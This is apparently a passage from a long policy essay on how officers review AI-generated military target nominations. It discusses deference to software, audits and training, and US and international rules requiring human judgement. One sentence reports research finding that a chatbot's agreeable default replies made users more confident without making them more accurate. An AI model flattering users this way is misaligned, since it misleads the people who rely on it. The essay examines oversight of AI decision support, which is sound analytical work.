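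The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) went further and opened with a section on restricted uses. It banned some uses, such as those that would violate constitutional civil rights, as PBS reported in *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise*. It set safeguards for others, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of these in writing, with a review at least once a year (Breaking Defense, 2024). Safeguards that an official can waive are weaker than a ban, but a written waiver at least records who widened the system's role and when, unlike a planner's change to a screen setting.

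Published limits can also loosen. In June 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a Western report on internal Pentagon documents (*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用*, 2026). According to this second-hand account, the revised US targeting doctrine states that humans initiate actions under the present rules, but that the armed forces may move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control.

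None of these American documents sets out task by task what a system such as Maven may do. Commanders may have set such limits in classified orders. Officers using the system could then follow them, but outsiders could not tell whether the limits are strict or whether anyone has checked that the system still stays within them.

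## Procedures that give the decision-maker real choices

Limits on a system's role help determine what reaches the approving officer. Approval still means little if the officer sees only one proposal, has two minutes to decide and cannot check how the system has labelled the target. Headquarters can change these conditions through their procedures, but most of the remedies require time or staff, which armed forces have been using AI to save. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on soldiers.

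### Several options, including not attacking

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, think AI in command works best as an "option generator" that gives people several courses of action, with the pros and cons of each, and leaves the choice to them. Their firmest rule is that the system must never offer only one option, because people would treat a lone proposal as authoritative. They also expect a range of options to help people under stress, who can wrongly convince themselves that they have only two choices.

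The 2025 article *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* is similarly optimistic. It predicts that small teams with AI agents will use the time staffs now spend on slides to vary the assumptions behind a plan, which will produce a wider range of options than traditional planning does.

The number of options is a poor guide to how much choice the decision-maker has. Ten plans to strike the warehouse may differ only in aircraft and bomb, and if it holds food, all ten are wrong. A headquarters could therefore require every set of options to include one without an attack and one that would still make sense if the target had been mislabelled. Continuing to watch the warehouse would meet both requirements.

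A system could also pad its list with weak alternatives, as human staffs sometimes do. To detect this, the headquarters could record how often commanders choose something other than the first option. If they never do in 200 decisions, either the first option was the best each time or commanders were not considering the others. Shuffling the order of the options would help to show which explanation is correct.

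French and Lindsay present an argument without trial results. The Air Force exercises showed that software can produce workable plans quickly, but *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds two qualifications to the best tool's score of 97%. The tool's supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the event was only a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish. The published scores measure speed and viability, not whether commanders choose better with more options.

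More options also take longer to read. If each option takes four minutes, a decision-maker who reviews 100 targets a day needs less than seven hours for one option per target and 20 hours for three.

### The power to send a proposal back

A list can still omit the option that the officer wants. The remedy is to let the officer give a third answer besides yes and no, by returning the file with a question or an instruction, such as "who last looked at this building?" or "plan this for three in the morning." The ICRC asks developers to design interfaces that let users challenge an output and that show how much weight each dataset carried and how current it is. An officer who sees that a ten-year-old label carried most of the weight can ask whether it is still correct.

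The power to return a file with a question is useful only if somebody answers the question. If officers return 15 of 100 files a day and each returned file takes a planner 40 minutes, planners have ten more hours of work a day. If the headquarters has no spare planners, returned files will pile up until officers learn to stop returning them. Officers will also stop if their superiors count each returned file as a failure.

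Some officers may misuse the power to return a file, for example by sending it back repeatedly to avoid putting their name to a decision. After a second return, the headquarters could require the officer to decide or pass the file to someone more senior.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different remedy for deference, which he calls evaluative AI. People consider their own hypotheses, and the software gives them the evidence for and against each one instead of recommending an answer and defending it.

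In the warehouse case, an officer might ask the software about two possibilities, "rocket store" and "food store". It would list forty frames of bakery vans as evidence for the food store, an intercepted call about launchers as evidence for the rocket store, and the lorries as consistent with both. The officer couldn't finish the task by accepting the software's conclusion, because it wouldn't provide one. Cummings and Guerlain did something similar when they removed the ranking from their missile display and left the operator to compare the candidates.

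Miller's paper sets out a framework whose value for targeting remains untested. The method depends on someone thinking of the right hypothesis. At Minab, an officer who compared "factory" with "arms depot" would have received evidence about two wrong answers. The software could suggest further hypotheses, and for any building near homes it should probably always suggest that the building is civilian.

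A system built on a language model might also be too agreeable. Defense One (2026) reports on a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default replies worked like confirmatory evidence, making users more confident but no closer to the truth. An officer who asks only about rockets should therefore also see the evidence against rockets, without having to request it.

### Judging before the machine's advice appears

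Another way to reduce deference is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the system's label. An analyst opens the file with the label and confidence score hidden, looks at the images and reports, and records what the building seems to be, how sure they are and what would change their mind. The label then appears, and if it differs from the analyst's judgement, a second person examines the file.

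French and Lindsay describe two aviation studies that show how much an automated cue can reduce people's own search for information. In a small 1992 study in a NASA flight simulator, an electronic checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the first engine, although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the second. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. Recordings showed that crews with the electronic checklist also tended to discuss much less information before acting. In the 1999 experiment in which nearly everyone followed a wrong instruction, people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems that it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97% of them.

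These gaps of 50 and 38 percentage points are large, but both studies compared different kinds of help, or help with no help. Neither tested whether people do better when they see the same advice later.

Tests of whether it helps to decide before seeing an AI system's advice come from civilian work. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI system's advice only after giving their own answer, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

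A study of professionals was less encouraging. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) observed 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional finding agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In the review formula, judging first may therefore raise the rejection rate for sound nominations as well as wrong ones. With only 19 participants, the size of any effect is uncertain.

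These two studies may not transfer to targeting, where the correct answer often stays unknown and the enemy may be trying to deceive the analyst. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants judged first and still usually gave way when the robot disagreed. Unlike a vet with an X-ray, however, they could not go back to the original image. Judging first probably helps most when people can recheck the evidence, so an army should not expect much from it if the file contains only a label and coordinates.

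The procedure is also slow. Three extra minutes for each of 340 targets, the average daily number in the Iran campaign, would add 17 hours of work a day. An army could reserve the procedure for targets near homes and for a random sample of the others.

### A second source that could disagree

The remedy for a wrong or incomplete file is cross-checking, which the ICRC expects of everyone who uses these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that although the software makes comparison easier, people may cross-check less themselves because they assume that the system "already cross-checks everything".

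A check is useful only if its result could be different when the label is wrong. Suppose a drone sees lorries outside a warehouse labelled as a rocket store. If analysts would see lorries at 90% of rocket stores and 80% of food stores, the sighting multiplies the odds of a rocket store by only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), which raises an initial 50% chance to 53%. Suppose the drone instead sees a crane lifting long crates, which analysts would see at 60% of rocket stores but only 5% of food stores. That sighting multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the same 50% chance to 92%. A screen might still show both sightings in the same way, as further confirmation of the label.

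For every check, an analyst should ask how often it would give the same result at an ordinary warehouse. The analyst should also trace the check's information to its origin, because information copied from the target database cannot correct errors in it. For a fixed building, the best check will often be a recent satellite image, examined by someone who hasn't seen the building's old label. Such checks compete with other units' needs for drones, satellites and analysts.

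### Tactical patience

Tactical patience means deliberately slowing down to get evidence that doesn't exist yet when the proposal arrives. In Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC argue that extra time lets soldiers see more, understand more and develop more options. Other units can move into position, and the army can issue a warning so civilians have time to shelter or leave.

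Stewart and Hinds discuss the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of the city. The head of Central Command said that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". A pattern of life is an assessment of who comes and goes around a possible target, and when. Software can't speed up this assessment, because it requires watching people's daily routines as they happen. A program could have searched months of old video in minutes, but that video would not have shown how people were behaving after the Taliban takeover.

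Supporters of faster software reply that it saves time on the early steps, so commanders can be more patient at the end. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people gain much of their understanding of a situation by working through the early steps. A War on the Rocks article similarly argues that laborious campaign planning made planners dwell on complex issues, and that speed threatens to leave them less time to do so. Some slow steps, such as copying coordinates by hand, may have taught people little, so an army has to decide which ones are worth keeping. The ICRC suggests building in pauses at certain points during planning as well as before the final decision.

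The serious objection to patience is that delay also costs lives. If the warehouse does hold rockets, the enemy may fire them at the city while analysts watch bakery vans. A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile:

deaths avoided by waiting = chance that the label is wrong × chance that waiting reveals it × deaths from a wrong strike

Suppose the label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a day of watching has an 80% chance of revealing the mistake, and a wrong strike would kill 30 people. Waiting a day then avoids 2.4 deaths on average. On a quiet day, there might be a 5% chance that the enemy fires rockets from this store and kills ten people, so waiting leads to 0.5 deaths on average, and the officer should wait.

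Now suppose a drone shows men loading rockets onto launchers outside. The chance of a deadly attack that day rises to 60%, so waiting costs six deaths. The sight of the rockets also makes a wrong label much less likely. If that chance falls to 1%, waiting avoids only 0.24 deaths. Both changes favour acting quickly. A full queue or a daily quota of strikes also makes a decision feel urgent, but neither gives the officer any new evidence about the building. (The calculation applies only to strikes that would be lawful.)

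The time allowed for a decision can therefore vary with urgency, from seconds for an incoming missile to days for a warehouse. Deciding what counts as urgent is difficult. In Kabul, commanders feared another attack after a bombing at the airport three days earlier, and they mistook the car they hit for a threat. An army could require someone whose performance isn't judged by the number of strikes to give a written reason for treating a target as urgent. It could also track how often staff use the label. If they mark 80% of planned strikes on buildings as urgent, the label no longer separates urgent cases from others.

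### Training, and the skill to judge a file

All these procedures depend on the reviewer being able to tell a good file from a bad one. The ICRC wants each user to learn how the particular system produces its output, where it fails and how people tend to misjudge it, and to keep practising in realistic exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that training, certification and better interfaces could at least partly address automation bias.

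Lectures alone will probably not achieve much, since warnings about bias have had little effect. Exercises with known errors seem more promising, because reviewers find out whether they were right, which seldom happens in real targeting.

Skills also fade without use. French and Lindsay describe how the US Naval Academy dropped and later restored its requirement to learn navigation by the stars. The fleet wanted a backup in case satellite navigation failed, and officers who know the basics are also more likely to notice when the electronic system is wrong. An officer who has built target files by hand is also better able to notice a badly built one. French and Lindsay worry even more about "moral deskilling", because weighing an attack against the harm to civilians also takes practice.

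In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI also gradually weakens senior commanders' ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. Commanders acquire this ability, which the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, through practice.

The best measurement of how using AI affects people's own skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed, and spotting a growth on a video is a different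 task from judging a target. But the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

Office work with chatbots may have a similar effect. According to Defense One, researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. There is much less evidence from military use. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the true effect of generative planning tools on human thinking "unexplored".

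### How staff cuts make the loss worse

Headquarters that use AI to reduce their staff lose skill in a second way, because fewer people learn the work. Probasco addressed the effect of AI on military judgement in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. CSET says the article deals particularly with the Pentagon's efforts to bring increasingly capable systems into operations and training. In their joint report, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list weaker critical thinking as a risk of decision-support software, and warn that armed forces may become less able to cope if a system fails.

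Richards and Arrington see advantages in smaller headquarters, which are easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect. But spare people help a staff keep working after it loses a network link or a section chief. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They want the Pentagon to test this in one headquarters first.

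Their division has a weakness, because the people who answer for information today often learned to judge it by producing it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts develop judgement. If one junior analyst in ten stays long enough to become a senior reviewer, a headquarters that needs ten senior reviewers must train 100 juniors. If software lets it manage with 20 juniors, it will eventually have only two, but the shortage may not show for a decade.

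In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them, and which soldiers must be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and test soldiers accordingly. In targeting, people must surely be able to judge unaided what a building contains, even if they usually have help.

Analysts can maintain that skill by working a share of the files by hand. If a headquarters with 20 analysts handles 100 files a day and withholds the software from 5% of them, each analyst works one file by hand every four days. At two hours a file, this takes ten hours of staff time a day. The headquarters can also compare the analysts' conclusions with the software's to keep testing both.

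### Reviews after the strike

Planned procedures can fail in use, so someone has to examine what happened. The ICRC wants prompt, objective after-action reviews that cover the reliability of the system's output, users' responses to it and the effects on civilians.

An army should decide in advance which findings would make it suspend the system, because a commander in the middle of a campaign has strong reasons to wait for more data. It also needs to review enough strikes to detect errors. If 5% of strikes hit the wrong place, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. The army could suspend only the task that failed, for instance by stopping the software from labelling buildings but letting it continue to sort photographs.

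These reviews cover only proposals that somebody approved, so they can't show whether officers rejected sound targets.

### An audit of approvals

An audit can fill part of that gap by giving officers cases with known answers. Auditors take old files in which they know what the building was, and change one thing. They might restore an outdated label, add a play area to the newest image, or pair the target with an infrared-guided weapon in unsuitable weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that software made this weapon-pairing mistake in an Air Force test. The auditors mix the altered files with sound ones, because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

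A planted nomination must never lead to a real strike. Exercises are the safest place to run the test. In a live system, engineers would have to block the approval from triggering a strike order, and check that block every time.

Suppose three officers each review 80 planted nominations, 40 wrong and 40 sound, among their other files, and record a first judgement before seeing the machine's label.

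| Measure | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations stopped, out of 40 | 38 | 30 | 12 |
| Sound nominations rejected, out of 40 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Typical time per file | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Files changed or sent back, per 100 | 1 | 12 | 35 |
| First judgements reversed after seeing the label, per 100 | 2 | 9 | 25 |

Officer A catches the most planted errors but also rejects three-quarters of the sound targets. Officer C takes longest and asks for the most changes, yet lets 28 of the 40 wrong nominations through. C may be leaving files open while doing other work, or asking for a smaller bomb without asking whether the building is a target at all. Only Officer B separates wrong nominations from sound ones reasonably well, despite taking less time and asking for fewer changes than C.

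Reversals are just as ambiguous. An officer may change a first judgement because the label drew attention to something real, or simply because the machine's label was different. Auditors can distinguish these cases only on the planted files, by counting how many reversals went from a right answer to a wrong one.

Planted errors test only the mistakes that auditors think of, and officers may learn to recognise which errors are planted. The samples are also small. If an officer stops 30 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so modest differences between officers could easily be due to chance.

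Any of these measures will become less reliable once officers' careers depend on it. If a headquarters rewards long reviews, officers will leave files open, and if it rewards changes, they will ask for trivial ones. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* cites the best-known military example of this problem, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's use of the "body count" to measure progress in Vietnam. It is therefore safer to use an audit to test working conditions than to rank officers.

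To find out how many files an officer can review properly in a day, auditors could give the same officers 20 files on one day, 60 on another and 120 on a third. Suppose the officers reject 80% of the files with planted errors when they have 20 to review, 75% when they have 60 and 35% when they have 120, while rejecting about the same share of sound targets each time. The headquarters then has a reason to cap the daily list at around 60 files per officer. If it wants to strike more targets than its officers can review under that cap, it has to find more reviewers.

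## What governments and suppliers require of the human decision

A headquarters can limit the length of its officers' daily lists or put dates on its sources without a new law. Whether it must do so depends on rules written by governments and AI companies, many of which date from 2026. One case is enough to compare these rules. An officer receives a file on a warehouse whose label is ten years old, but the file doesn't show the label's date. The screen shows one proposal, a strike at midday, and the officer approves it after spending 20 seconds on the file. If this approval satisfies a rule, that rule requires only that a human say yes.

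Nominal approval may well already breach the legal duty to verify targets, but that duty is general. A more specific rule could specify what an officer must know and be able to do before approving a target.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy starts from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Under the directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

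The United States defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. No single level could suit both missile defence and a planned strike, but somebody then has to set the level for each kind of attack. The directive gives no minimum time and no list of what an officer must see.

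That question would not arise in the warehouse officer's case anyway, because the directive governs weapons and the software that nominated the building is not a weapon. The directive might apply to the bomb's guidance system, but not to the target list.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the Pentagon to update its definitions and notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. A better definition would help with weapons, but it would do little for target lists unless the Pentagon's directive also covered systems that do not fire weapons.

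### The House provision on target lists

The House of Representatives has proposed that extension. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, its version of the annual defence bill, would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies so that they also govern AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The section names target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

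The committee's text would certainly bring the warehouse software under the policy, but the Pentagon, not Congress, would decide whether 20 seconds is enough for an approval. The text lists subjects on which the Pentagon must write rules, including human involvement, testing, training and the power to override a system, but sets no standard for any of them. It also calls for "realistic and combat-effective" rules on operator intervention and for procedures to field software rapidly after major changes. The Pentagon could meet all these requirements and still allow the 20-second approval.

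The reporting requirement may be the more useful part. The Pentagon would have to tell the congressional defence committees twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems and uses it had reviewed and which it had approved, restricted or suspended. Members could at least ask why a system tested for one task had been approved for another.

Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight but expects Congress to have trouble loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. That is a good reason to leave technical thresholds to the Pentagon, but a weaker reason to leave the officer's working conditions out of legislation, since people will not read files any faster as the software improves.

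### Six bills in the Senate

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compared them and found that nearly all require some form of human control but none fully defines it. The bills don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs, or what happens when operators have to validate hundreds of recommendations quickly.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to regulating human approval of AI-recommended targets. It explicitly covers "target recommendation for lethal operations". AI could support analysis and recommendations, but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". The person who decides must have the "practical ability" to override the system and, as far as is technically feasible, access to the information needed to understand the basis of a significant recommendation.

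A label's date is easy to show, so a screen that gave no way to find it would probably break this rule. A lawyer could also argue that nobody has the practical ability to override a proposal in 20 seconds. A headquarters would reply that the date was one click away and the reject button worked. The bill sets no minimum time, and its section on human accountability does not require a second option.

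Gillibrand's bill is stronger on the stages before approval. An official at under secretary level or above would have to approve each such use in writing before deployment. The Pentagon would first have to complete realistic tests and a legal review, and document the intended missions, the intended "target or decision sets" and the known ways the system fails. In effect, these requirements would set a signed limit on the system's role. If a system were approved for one region and one kind of target, someone could later check its use against that written limit.

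Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* puts more emphasis on who is accountable for an attack. It would make a designated commander accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. That commander would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. This would shift blame away from the last officer to press a button, who often takes the blame now. But a senior commander can't read hundreds of files a day, and the word "class" would allow one person to be accountable for strikes they have never looked at.

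Schiff's bill would also require real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of a system's data, which might have exposed the old label. It is less certain which targeting tools the bill would cover. Its rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. A targeting platform connected to an artillery battery could count as part of a weapon system, but a program that only produces a list of targets might not.

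Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the context and being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force. In Just Security's view, the bill comes closest to defining meaningful control. However, its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and three of them apply only "when appropriate given system design". A supplier could design a system that gives people little chance to intervene, then argue that intervention is not appropriate to the design.

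Two parts of Kelly's bill would help the approving officer more than its more prominent provisions. The first would test operators regularly on identifying targets by hand and let them report a poor interface without fear of reprisal. The second would have the Pentagon keep a central record of incidents, including cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement but nobody carried out the attack. This record would include some of the rejected nominations that reviews after a strike leave out.

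Just Security describes the other three bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained people do. Cummings proposed a similar test, and both are hard to apply because nobody has good figures on how often trained people err. Having to collect those figures would be useful in itself. Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to find out when AI improves or degrades the abilities of the people who use it. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed concentrate on testing and certification, and would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement each needs to limit the risk to life. This could turn the flexible word "appropriate" into a set of levels, if someone attaches conditions to each.

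### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote much of this into its version of the defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It would require systems to allow supervision and termination, have fail-safes for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

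Nearly all of these requirements concern control over a machine that is already running. In Villar's terms, they secure control but not judgement. The officer in the warehouse case has plenty of this kind of control, since the software waits for an answer, the reject button works and the system records everything.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft bill as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would put the directive's phrase into law, so a later defence secretary could not drop the requirement with a memo. But the draft's list of controls does little to explain what the phrase means for someone approving a target.

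Part of the appeal may be having a person to hold responsible. In Small Wars Journal (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, attributes the measure to concern that autonomous systems could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". An officer who approves everything meets that concern, because an investigator can identify the officer even if they made no real decision.

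The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be responsible for enforcement and would have to show that systems work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### A second source for every target

Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bipartisan *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Because of the word "or", oversight alone would be enough. A person who watches and can intervene would satisfy the rule, and so would an officer who has 20 seconds to decide.

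Under the bill, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target for five years after enactment. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a check against a non-AI source. The bill's wording is looser, requiring "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If software flags a warehouse and a person adds one line to the software's report, the report is no longer exclusively generated by AI.

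The strike on the school in Minab shows a more serious weakness in the bill, because the outdated label was in an official database. If AI had proposed the building, an officer could have complied with the bill by checking the proposal against that entry and finding that they matched. A better wording would require recent evidence that does not come from the original label.

Still, this is the only proposal that would make someone check information beyond what is on the screen for every target, and even a loose version could catch mistakes that approval without such a check would miss. It exempts missile defence, where a second check would often come too late. It would also require a report to Congress on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not on how many wrong strikes they had stopped.

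The table sets out how each rule would apply to the warehouse.

| Rule | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | What must the approving person have? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Appropriate judgement, undefined |
| House Armed Services Committee | Yes | Whatever the Pentagon decides |
| Gillibrand's bill | Yes | The basis of the recommendation, where feasible, and a practical ability to override |
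| Schiff's bill | If it belongs to a weapon system | Feedback on the quality of the data |
| Kelly's bill | Partly, as its definitions concern weapons | Information on decision logic, where practicable |
| Beyer's bill | Probably, but "AI-enabled system" has no definition | A second source, for five years |

### Why a minimum time is hard to write

None of these proposals specifies how long a review must last. The advocacy group ARI has suggested a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack, and presumes that human judgement exercised in less time is unreliable. It says the rule must allow exceptions.

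A five-second minimum would rule out the very fastest approvals. But at that pace one officer could approve 720 targets an hour, or the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran in 83 minutes. The cursory checks that an Israeli officer described took four times as long. A legal minimum could also become the normal pace, because a headquarters can cite it when someone complains.

A critic of the Beyer bill in Small Wars Journal worries that officials could turn a law meant to protect judgement into a rigid demand for real-time approval, which a unit under attack by a drone swarm could not meet. The objection is sound for defence against incoming weapons, which the bill exempts, but weak for planned strikes. For those, a limit on files per reviewer would probably work better than a minimum review time, which reviewers could more easily meet just by waiting.

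### The defence act and the directive in December 2026

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It combines the defence bill that the Senate committee reported on 16 June with the one that the House passed on 22 July. Negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop what either chamber proposed, so the committee versions show what lawmakers were willing to support but do not bind the Pentagon.

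Even quick enactment would not change the officer's working conditions soon. The House committee's timetable would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive, without requiring it to suspend any current operation or program in the meantime. The 2023 wording could therefore remain in force until about the end of 2027. Meanwhile, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

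### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also impose conditions, at least in principle. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted its Pentagon contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the proposed safeguards, and Anthropic objected. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, as Just Security recounts. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

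The company's two concerns reappeared in Congress within months. According to Bloomberg Tax, the Senate draft would restrict lethal force without human judgement and ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Such limits arguably belong in law, because a government can fairly object to a private supplier deciding how its armed forces fight. A law would also bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by replacing one.

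Neither route would have affected the warehouse. A ban on fully autonomous weapons covers only the fifth of Sharkey's five levels, and an officer who approves a single proposal is at the third. Such a ban can make nominal approval more attractive. If a contract forbids an army from using a drone that finds and attacks lorries by itself, the army can add a person who confirms each lorry with one click. The drone would then comply, although it would hit almost exactly the same lorries.

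The usual reason for the ban on autonomous attack is that today's models are not reliable enough to kill without supervision. The same concern applies to target recommendations. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and its reviewer approves everything, one strike in ten will be wrong, just as if the system had fired by itself. Concern about reliability therefore justifies a limit on autonomous attack only if the human review must also meet some standard of quality.

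A supplier of AI models is badly placed to enforce that condition because it can't see classified operations or decide how many reviewers a headquarters employs. The company that builds the targeting platform has more influence because it designs the screen reviewers use. It could display the age of every label, record how long each file stayed open, and put a button for returning a file next to the one for approving it. The Pentagon could require these features in the purchase contract without having to agree with the seller about ethics.

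### International texts

Like the American rules, international rules reflect broad agreement on human judgement but set few conditions for it. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI generally, not just weapons. It also calls on states to train the people who use or approve AI systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and an officer who completes that training could still face a 20-second deadline.

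A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has produced similar texts with less and less support from the major powers. China and the United States both backed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint agreed in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not.

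The only talks aimed at a possible treaty on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met there since 2017. Its mandate was to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

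Its draft deals with weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, so even the strictest version would not cover the warehouse officer's case. The UN General Assembly has opened a broader discussion of military AI, with informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. That discussion covers decision-support systems, but participants in informal exchanges do not draft rules.

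### States that resist binding rules

The United States and Russia say that existing humanitarian law is enough. In late 2025, they and Israel were among the few states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which more than 150 states supported. Israel has argued for years that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. India considers a treaty premature and wants discussion to stay within the weapons convention.

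China says it favours a ban, but only on weapons that hardly any army would want. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and that can evolve by themselves, among other features. Britain opposes a new treaty but has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility, and the alliance has since bought its own version of Maven.

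Israel's stated rule that analysts must examine every target independently is stricter than most of these texts, and a 20-second check would violate it. If Abraham's sources are right, commanders let officers skip the examination, so a well-worded requirement does little without a record of whether people follow it.

The claim that existing law is enough is stronger for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because a person clearly decides on the attack and the duties to verify the target and take precautions clearly fall on people. But states that rely on this argument should be willing to explain what those duties require of someone at a screen with 100 files to review, and few have done so in public.

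A treaty on the quality of approval would be almost impossible to police. Inspectors who can count missiles can't watch how long a foreign officer looks at a file, and no army will hand its targeting logs to a rival. National rules with internal audits therefore look more promising. Verification would be easier among allies. NATO members that plan strikes together on the same software could agree on what an approving officer must see, and check the logs of their joint operations against that standard.
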